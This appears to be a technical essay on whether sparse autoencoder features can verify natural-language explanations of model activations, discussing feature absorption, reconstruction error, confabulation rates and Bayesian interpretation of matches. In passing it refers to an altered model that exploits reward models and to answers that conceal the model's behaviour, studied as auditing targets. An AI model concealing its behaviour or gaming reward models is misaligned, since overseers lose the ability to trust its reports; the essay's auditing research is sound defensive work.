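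Public tools don't always read the same layer. The NLA that Anthropic released for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 53, whereas *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses an SAE for layer 50. A gap of three layers may matter little. In a small reproduction of the NLA method, *Exploring Generalization in NLA’s* found that a verbalizer outperformed a shuffled control on all but three of the model's layers, so a verbalizer can interpret activations from layers it was not trained on. The information at those layers may still differ, however.

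An explanation and a feature list can also disagree because of which tokens the features are averaged over. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, where one answer conceals the model's behaviour and the other confesses it. The features distinguished the two kinds of answer when the researchers averaged activations over the answer alone, but not when they included the rest of the conversation. Auditors are advised to look for claims that recur across several NLA explanations. If they average SAE features over a long stretch of text to match those claims, they may dilute the features that would have supported the claims.

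Anthropic has also released a Llama 3.3 70B version of the model that exploits reward models, with its training data. Outside researchers could use it to measure how often a check for SAE support rejects claims known to be true. They would have to allow for the gap between layers 50 and 53, and for an NLA that did not start from the altered model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

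### What a mismatch allows an auditor to conclude

When a claim has no matching feature, the dictionary may not contain the concept. An auditor can check by running the SAE on a few texts that are clearly about the concept, and on similar texts that are not, to see whether any feature separates them. For the altered Haiku model, a few paragraphs about biased reward models would have been enough for a first test.

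If no feature separates the texts, the missing match is not evidence against the claim. If a feature does separate them but is inactive on the token in question, the claim becomes more doubtful. In the earlier illustration, 79 percent of true claims and 25 percent of false ones had a match, so a missing match is $0.75/0.21 \approx 3.6$ times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. If the dictionary lacks the concept, any match is due to chance, so 75 percent of both true and false claims go unmatched and the ratio is 1.

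The auditor can narrow the doubt further by splitting a claim into parts. The claim that the model had computed 491 implies that it had computed a number ending in 91, which the features do support. When a claim joins several concepts, the auditor can check each concept separately, but needs other evidence, such as an attribution graph, to check the relation between them. Even after these steps, an unmatched claim could be an invention or a correct reading of something that no linear feature can represent.

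A feature that contradicts a claim is stronger evidence against it than the lack of a matching feature. Suppose an explanation of the tool-call transcript gave the model's precomputed answer as 492, while the strongest features on the same token were for "ends in 91". The usual support score would count the claim only as unmatched. A judge that recorded contradictions separately would give the auditor a better reason to reject the claim.

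A feature that matches no claim in the explanation shows at most that the explanation is incomplete. Whether the omission matters depends on what the feature does, and even the strongest features on a token may have little effect on what the model writes next. OpenAI warns of a related problem that arises when people compare a model that shows an unwanted behaviour with a similar one that does not. The features whose activation differs most may not cause the behaviour, so OpenAI's researchers use attribution to look for features that probably do.

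An auditor who finds a deception feature that the explanation doesn't mention can estimate the feature's effect on the output and generate more explanations of the same activation. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so a concept missing from one explanation may appear in the next. If the feature clearly affects the output and ten explanations all leave it out, chance probably isn't the reason. The auditor then shouldn't be reassured when that NLA's explanations of other activations don't mention deception.

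## Whether SAE features are the model's own features

When a claim in a text explanation matches no active feature, an auditor may conclude that the activation doesn't encode it. The auditor is then treating the SAE's dictionary as a list of the concepts the model itself uses. The conclusion depends on five assumptions, and each can be false even if the others are true.

| Assumption | Effect on SAE support if it is false |
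|---|---|
| Linearity: the model stores each concept as a direction, and few concepts are active at once | No single feature may be able to match a true claim |
| Recovery: SAE training finds these directions | The judge compares claims with directions that are not the model's |
| Uniqueness: every training run finds the same directions | Another SAE gives the same explanation a different score |
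| Completeness: no direction is missing | True claims about missing concepts go unmatched |
| Relevance: the features affect what the model computes | A match may concern something the model never uses |

In their survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between recovering the right directions, giving them meaningful descriptions, explaining the model's computation and being useful in practice. They separate these because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

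### Concepts that are not single directions

In the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that such a sum contains no information about order. If a network stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 by adding one vector per number, it would get the same sum for 2, 7, 1. Yet small networks learn to reverse such sequences perfectly, so they must store the order. Sentences raise the same problem, since "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts.

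Zhang and McCoy propose that a network combines each item with its role before adding:

$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the item, such as "actor", and $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as subject. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The researchers fitted this structure to activations of three language models on short sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. It explained over 60 percent of the variance in each model's activations.

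This result doesn't rule out linear features, because each pair of item and role is still a direction. A dictionary could contain "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but it would need a separate feature for each occupation in each role. If it contained only "actor", "chef" and "seeing", its features would equally support the explanations "the actor sees the chef" and "the chef sees the actor".

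Other concepts take up more than one dimension. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from GPT-2, where weekday names form a circle in the part of the activation that a group of SAE features reconstructs. A position on the circle takes two coordinates, so no single feature can represent it, but several together can.

### How many true features training recovers

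Even if a model stores its concepts as sparse directions, training an SAE may not find them. Nobody can test this directly on a language model, because its true features are unknown. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They matched the SAEs to this data, giving them 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones.

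In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

An SAE can rebuild activations fairly well with so few of the true features partly because some features are much more common than others. In this data, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all occurrences. Uneven frequencies aren't the only reason, though. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but the other designs still recovered almost none while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

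TopK's success also depends on how many features it keeps per input, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, with 128 true features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of them when it kept 20 features per input and 23.4 percent when it kept 50.

These percentages don't carry over to real models. The artificial features were independent, whereas real concepts often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues expect such correlations to make recovery harder. TopK again did best when they repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. The bias towards common features is more likely to carry over because it comes from minimizing the average error. It is consistent with the SAE's lack of a feature for reward-model bias.

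### Partly random SAEs

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used an indirect test. If high scores on the usual measures show that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that is prevented from learning them should score much lower. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Fixed random directions.** The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
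- **Nearly random directions.** The directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Fixed random encoder.** Random weights determine which activations each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

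| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is how accurately a single feature identifies a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the features alters one fact without altering others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. A fourth measure is how well labels predict where features activate. The trained SAE scored 0.90 on this measure, and the best restricted version scored 0.87.

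Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline is best on all of them. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing, and in 20 of 30 for editing.

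The baseline with nearly random directions can also learn a considerable amount from the data. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so more than a third of its squared length can be learned from the data. The baseline's encoder is unrestricted.

The baseline with a fixed random encoder is the most relevant one for checking text explanations, because the encoder determines which features appear on the judge's list. Only about 30 percent of that baseline's features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, so training the encoder makes a clear difference. But accurate labels alone don't show that the features belong to the model. A researcher could recompute SAE support with a partly random SAE for the same layer. If the score hardly dropped, the original agreement would be poor evidence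 that the explanation matches the model's own features.

### Different features from different training runs

SAE training starts from random values, so a second run on the same activations can produce a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature as shared if the other dictionary has a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. They cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only 30 percent of their features.

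The features that most affect a model's predictions sometimes recur less reliably across runs than features overall. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In five of their ten models, two runs shared 47 to 63 percent of all features but only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important.

They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries on certain tokens. Because of these values, most of the variance in the affected models lies along a single direction $u$. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strengths, so it has no preference between one feature along $u$ and several features that point partly along it. For example, an SAE can rebuild $10u$ with one feature, or with two that also contain some other direction $v$:

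$$5(u + v) + 5(u - v) = 10u$$

Any $v$ works, so each run can produce a different one. Removing the first of these two features leaves $5u - 5v$, which contains a component along $v$ that was not in the original activation. The resulting harm to the model's predictions makes the feature look important.

Changes to the training largely fixed this for the important features. On GPT-2, a penalty on feature strengths raised the share of important features that recur in another run from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no effect on reconstruction. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training raised the share to between 73 and 99.5 percent. But across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so roughly half of all features still had no close counterpart in another run.

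A feature that doesn't recur may still be meaningful. Delisle and Tan also cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features often don't recur, but the subspaces they span mostly do. Two SAEs can therefore contain much the same information but divide it into different features. Because the judge reads labels for individual features, it can still reach different verdicts on the same claim depending on which SAE is used.

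A researcher can measure this by computing SAE support with several SAEs trained from different random starts. If a claim matches a feature in all of them, the match doesn't depend on one particular random start. The extra compute is modest for small models, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

### Splitting and combining concepts

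The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature may split into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm to an SAE comparison, because either label supports the claim that a word starts with L.

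Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts that the model represents separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active for each object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features even if the model stores colour and shape separately.

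Leask and colleagues looked for combined features by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE described each direction as a sum of about four pieces from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the labels of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. The pieces explained 55 percent of the variance of the directions, so many features are partly, but not entirely, combinations of these pieces.

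Suppose an explanation claims that a text is about a famous scientist. A small dictionary might list "scientists" and "famous people", which support the claim directly. A large one might list only "Albert Einstein", so the judge would have to know that Einstein was a famous scientist. Neither dictionary is wrong, and Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the size that suits the task.

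### When one feature absorbs another

When a specific feature already includes a general concept, the SAE leaves the general feature off and uses one fewer active feature. This is called absorption, and it can leave a true claim about the general concept without a matching active feature. The Einstein feature suggests how this can happen, since it contains a component for words starting with E.

Suppose an explainer describes the activation at the word "lion" and claims that the word starts with L. The model does encode this, as a direction $u$. It encodes the animal as a perpendicular direction $v$. Both have length 1, and the activation is $u + v$. Two invented dictionaries can rebuild it equally well:

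| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with L" | direction $u$, strength 1 | direction $u$, strength 0 |
| "lions" | direction $v$, strength 1 | direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, strength 1.41 |
| Rebuilt activation | $u + v$ | $u + v$ |
| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Claim that the word starts with L | supported | unsupported |

In the dictionary with absorption, the "starts with L" feature can have the strength $\text{ReLU}((u - v) \cdot x)$, which is 1 for other words that start with L and 0 for "lion". The feature therefore looks reliable to anyone who tests it on "lamp" and "letter". Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, but the one with absorption has the smaller penalty, so training tends to produce it. The sparsity penalty thus changes a claim about the same activation from supported to unsupported. A judge could still find the claim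 supported by working out that "lions" starts with L, but then the evidence would come from the judge's knowledge of spelling.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature has about a fifth of the general feature's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction but fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction as the general feature normally would.

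The researchers then tested whether the model used this information when asked for the word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature affected the answer far more than removing any other feature. When they first removed the feature's "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was using information about the first letter that would not have appeared in any label on the list.

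Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. Two papers on newer SAE designs, *Tree SAE* (2026) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), still use first-letter tasks to measure absorption.

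This gives an auditor less reason to trust a feature because it separates texts about deception from other texts. The feature can be inactive on a token where the model encodes deception, because a narrower feature has absorbed that case. The judge may still find a match if the narrower feature has an informative label, but if the label names only a particular word, as with "short", the claim will seem to have no basis.

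### What the SAE fails to rebuild

Some of the information in an activation is in the SAE's error term and not in any active feature. An error term that makes up 20 percent of an activation's squared length can contain four perpendicular concepts that account for 5 percent each. An explainer receives the whole activation, so it can describe these concepts correctly even though no active feature supports the description.

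Leask and colleagues tested whether small SAEs miss whole concepts or only represent them coarsely. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the rebuilt activations improved, the feature contained something the smaller SAE lacked. If they got worse, it mostly duplicated existing features. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's average squared error rose from 2.70 where this feature was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, about twice the larger SAE's increase.

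The usual figure for variance explained can hide how much is missing. Let $w$ be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction. If the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, as Delisle and Tan found, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w}$$

In GPT-2, $w$ is about 0.97. An SAE that leaves 14 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained misses only $0.03 \times 0.14 \approx 0.004$ of the total, so a researcher would report that it explains 99.6 percent. The effect was most extreme in Qwen2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Models with less extreme activations are less affected, and some public SAEs avoid much of the problem by normalizing activations before training.

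The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct may contain meaningful structure. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Engels and colleagues, who found that a linear function of the activation can predict much of this error. The error therefore varies with the activation in a regular way, though this doesn't show which concepts it contains. Measuring the size of the error for each token, preferably excluding the dominant direction, takes almost no computation, so researchers can report it next to SAE support. When the error is large, a claim's failure to match any SAE feature is weaker evidence that the claim was invented.

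### Whether the model uses the features

An activation can contain a feature that plays no part in the model's computation. Experiments on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, show how this can happen. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of such networks and, in several settings, got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A plausible reason is that even a random network passes on information about which words it received, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words.

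An auditor checking a text explanation can use such features to confirm that the model's input mentions ferries, for example, but not that the model has drawn any conclusion about them. The auditor can also find the mention of ferries by reading the input.

SAE features often do no better than simpler methods at detecting and changing what a model represents. If they were the units the model works with, they should be good tools for both. Some studies found that classifiers using SAE features beat classifiers using the original activations, but the apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added stronger baselines that combined the original activations from many tokens.

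In one test of steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations), researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, 20 and 25, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the SAE.

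These results count more against SAEs as tools than against the claim that their features are the model's own. The best direction for steering may combine many features that the model does use, and a classifier with access to the whole activation can use information in the SAE's error term. Removing a feature isn't conclusive either, because a model that uses the feature may still give the same answer without it if the same information is available by another route.

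### The case for SAE features

Some of the most negative findings about SAEs come from researchers who don't reject them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and Leask and colleagues think SAEs may be useful even if they don't find a unique set of features.

The most direct evidence in favour comes from interventions. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted the effects of features from the model's weights alone. An active feature adds its direction to the residual stream, which raises the probability of some output tokens more than others. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the ten tokens with the largest predicted increase were all about cold, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

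To test the predictions, Liu and Deng removed 100 such features per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most strongly. For each one, they also removed a control, a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of predicted tokens. In 88 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the chosen feature changed the score of its top predicted token more than removing the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features and at most 0.13 for the controls.

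This shows that some SAE features affect the output in a predictable way. The test covers only features with a coherent set of tokens, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models at the researchers' thresholds. It also uses each feature's strongest activation, where an effect is easiest to find. Because the researchers chose features that point towards particular output tokens, part of the effect follows from the selection, especially in late layers.

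Successful interventions also don't prove that a feature is one of the model's own units. The partly random SAE, with its nearly random directions, did as well as the trained one on editing. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that adding a direction to an activation can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. This objection applies less to removing an active feature, but Delisle and Tan's example with $u$ and $v$ shows that removal can also disturb the activation in unintended ways.

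Another argument is that an SAE can invent very little. A feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so a storm feature can fire only if the activation points to some extent in that feature's direction. A verbalizer might write "storm" just because a storm would explain why a ferry stayed in port. The SAE's encoder has no general knowledge with which to make that guess.

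The encoder can still make mistakes because directions overlap. If the directions for ferries and storms have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a ferry component of strength 30 adds about 3 to the sum for storms, which may be enough to pass the threshold. Leask and colleagues cite evidence that related concepts tend to have similar directions. False activations may therefore be most common among related concepts, which are also the ones a verbalizer is most likely to guess.

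Finally, an incomplete dictionary can still reveal that one explainer is less accurate than another. In the earlier illustration with lucky matches, the expected support was $0.25 + 0.54p$, where $p$ is the share of true claims. Suppose the dictionary contains the relevant concept for only 40 percent of claims, and the rest match by luck 25 percent of the time whether or not they are true. The expected support is then

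$$0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.54p \approx 0.25 + 0.22p$$

An explainer with 90 percent true claims would score 0.44, and one with 60 percent would score 0.38. With a complete dictionary, the gap would be 0.16 instead of 0.06. The better explainer still scores higher, but a researcher needs about six times as many claims to measure the difference as reliably. This assumes that both explainers make the same proportion of claims about concepts missing from the dictionary. If the better one makes more such claims, perhaps because it describes the activation in more detail, it could get the lower score.

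### Dictionaries built from known attributes

A researcher who knows which concepts matter can construct a direction for each one directly. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attributes that the model uses for this task: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

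For each value of an attribute, they subtracted the average activation over all sentences from the average over sentences with that value:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{the single name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They then approximated each activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute. The researchers know what every direction in this supervised dictionary stands for, so they don't need a language model to label the directions. To test the dictionary, they replaced the vector for one name with the vector for another and checked whether the model made the same prediction as on a sentence that contained the second name.

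Supervised dictionaries are a realistic standard for SAEs. Some SAEs came close to it, including TopK SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on sentences of this kind, especially when the researchers chose the best features for each edit. SAEs with fixed random directions did significantly worse, which is further evidence that training finds something useful. However, SAEs trained on general web text also did worse than those trained on the task, and an auditor checking text explanations will usually have only a general-purpose SAE.

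Researchers could also use this method to check explanations. To check the claim that "lion" starts with L, they could average the activations on many words that start with L, subtract the average over all words, and measure how far the activation at "lion" points in the resulting direction. Absorption can't hide the concept because the method has no sparsity penalty. The same approach could supply a direction for reward-model bias where an SAE has none.

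Makelov and colleagues identify the work of finding the right attributes for each task as the main limitation. This is less of a problem when checking an explanation, because the concepts to test are already in its claims. But the researcher also needs texts that differ in the concept and in little else. If all the texts about reward-model bias were academic papers and the others were not, the direction would partly represent academic writing. Claims about the model's private conclusions are even harder to check. To build a direction for the model's suspicion that it is being tested, a researcher would first need texts on which the model definitely suspects this.

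## What agreement says about truth

A match with an SAE feature is evidence for a claim only if false claims usually fail to match. Two results in the NLA paper suggest that many false claims do match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the explanations, but that the explanations also made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Both results make sense if the features confirm a claim's topic but not its details.

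### Right themes and wrong details

To study the false claims, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text of the kind used in pretraining. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the claims that a reader could check against the text, judged whether each was true, and rated how specific it was. The researchers call Haiku generally reliable as a judge, though it sometimes miscategorized claims.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that claims about themes were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims about entities and 24 percent for claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one claim described the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty, another named a historical figure called Jungjong, and the most specific claims gave details such as supposed quotations.

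Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one claim in the NLA's explanation was that the passage refers to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" (the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty). This is a real work, but according to the researchers the passage doesn't mention it.

A lenient judge would accept a feature labeled "Korean history" as support for all of these claims, whether or not the passage mentions Jungjong or the Sillok. This is an inference, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how often false claims had SAE support. Denamganaï points out that if a specific claim is true, so is every broader claim it entails. The reverse doesn't hold, so a feature that confirms the broad claim can rule out only details that belong to another subject.

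Repetition was a better sign of truth. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Themes probably recur more than details, so part of this pattern may come from the difference between themes and details. Comparing equally specific claims would show how much repetition itself adds.

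Agreement is better evidence of truth when wrong answers are unlikely to coincide. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that in the secret-word game, an activation oracle's single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent were right, though only 19.4 percent of the items remained. Wrong guesses rarely coincided because they could be any of many words. In contrast, a feature for Korean history is consistent with many different wrong details about Korea.

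### How much a match should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim with a match is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{match} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

Suppose 25 percent of detailed claims are true, close to the rate for the Opus 4.6 NLA, and 90 percent of the true ones match a feature. The other numbers are also invented. With broad features, 70 percent of false claims match too, and with specific features only 10 percent do. For 1,000 claims, this gives:

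| | Broad features | Specific features |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with a match | 225 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| False claims with a match | 525 of 750 | 75 of 750 |
| SAE support | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Share of matched claims that are true | 30% | 75% |

With broad features, a match raises the probability that a claim is true only from 25 to 30 percent. SAE support is 0.75, which an auditor might well call strong agreement, even though three quarters of the claims are false. Specific features cut the score by more than half but make each match much stronger evidence that the claim is true.

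A missing match can be more informative than a match. With the broad features, 25 true claims and 225 false ones have no match, so an unmatched claim has a 10 percent chance of being true. This assumes that the dictionary covers nearly all the true claims, which may not hold for real dictionaries.

The probability that a matched claim is true also depends on how often such claims are true to begin with. Among claims about themes, 64 percent are true, and a match with the same broad features raises the probability to 70 percent. The auditor's confidence would come mostly from that starting rate rather than from the SAE.

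If the SAE judge grades claims about the text separately, a researcher can check those claims against the text and measure the rate of false matches. A researcher can also change one detail in each true claim, such as the name of a king, and count how many of the altered claims still match. If nearly all of them do, the features confirm only the subject.

### Better reconstruction and less support from the text

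*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured false claims in explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model, split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. In another test, the same model saw only the explanation and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

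| NLA for | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The second column includes claims that the text neither states nor rules out, so not all of its claims are false. The verdicts come from an automated judge. The explanations contain a lot of information about the text, even though the text doesn't support most of their claims.

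Choosing a continuation may require little more than the topic, so Lek and colleagues also used a harder test. They paired closely related texts and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. For example, if Alice lent Bob a book in one text and Bob lent it to Alice in the other, the question might be who lent the book. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess between two answers. In the researchers' own NLAs, late in training, the right explanation typically made the correct answer about 1.4 to 1.6 times as probable. The explanations therefore contain some information about the particular text, but much less than the near-perfect scores on continuations suggest.

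The researchers also trained NLAs with the standard method on the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. An index of confabulation rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The index gives equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects, so it doesn't measure false claims alone, but the share of unsupported claims also rose. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found a similar trend in its own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, where the average plausibility of claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, had found that the rate of confabulation stayed flat for the Claude models. The studies used different models and judges, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

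One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests why better reconstruction doesn't require true claims. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation instead gives several invented names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. These wrong names may still help the reconstructor because they indicate that the text has just given someone's real name. An SAE feature labeled "stage names and real names" would support the false claims for the same reason.

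Some true information also doesn't raise the standard reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is still zero and the reward doesn't change. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right.

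Compared with the standard method, this reward lowered the share of unsupported claims from 83.7 to 71.9 percent for Qwen, from 77.8 to 60.8 percent for Gemma and from 81.3 to 72.8 percent for Apertus. The explanations were about as useful in the other tests. The rise in unsupported claims is therefore partly avoidable, although most claims still lack support.

### Errors with a common source

A verbalizer and an SAE share several sources of error, so they may agree on a specific false claim. This would seldom happen if their errors were independent.

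SAEs and NLAs are both trained on reconstruction, which favours whatever makes up a large part of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs' scores on two tests rose early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. One test was about when a book was written, and the other was about the technique a model used to solve a math problem. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have replaced information that an auditor would have wanted. SAEs could lose such information for a similar reason. If neither the explanation nor the feature list mentions deception, both omissions may have the same cause, so the auditor shouldn't count them as independent findings.

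The reconstruction objective also does little to make claims true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by asking Claude to write false statements for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. For a text about strength training, it described a book on exercise programs. A feature for exercise would support that false description as much as a true one. The experiment used one small model and a reduced training set, so reconstruction and truth may be more closely linked in other settings.

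The explanations and the feature labels could also share errors because both depend on language models. Claude writes the examples for the warm start, a language model usually writes the feature labels, and a language model judges the matches. Suppose all of them tend to associate historical Korean texts with the Joseon dynasty. The explanation of a text about an earlier dynasty could then contain the same mistake as the feature label, and the judge would rate the two a perfect match.

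In the example with specific features, 10 percent of false claims matched. If a fifth of the false claims came from shared habits like this and matched 90 percent of the time, the overall rate would rise to

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

A matched claim would then be true 54 percent of the time instead of 75. Using models from different developers for the labels and the judging should help, but models trained on much the same web text may still have the same habits.

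Finally, both methods may do little more than restate the input, which the auditor could read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that NLA explanations sometimes quote sentences from the text, and many SAE features respond to particular words.

### What a reader of the text could have written

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested whether two earlier explainers, Patchscopes and a model trained on LatentQA, did better than a model that only reads the text. The questions asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it by looking inside a model but not by prompting it.

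On Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA explainer was right 64 percent of the time and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same Llama model, given the original text and the question but no activations, also scored 64 percent. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68 percent, LatentQA 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent. These questions therefore can't show whether an explainer reads anything from the activations beyond what is in the input text.

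An explainer doesn't receive the original text, but it might recover that text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations on all its tokens, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The score was again 64 percent, averaged over the six kinds of question. An explainer could therefore answer well by recovering the input and then using general knowledge.

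To test whether the explanations drew on the explained model's knowledge or the explainer's own, the researchers fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people. When each person's attributes matched stereotypes associated with their name, the LatentQA explainer named the right country for 72 percent of the people. If the researchers shuffled the attributes before fine-tuning, it was right for only 3 percent, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. With invented names and attributes, every score was zero.

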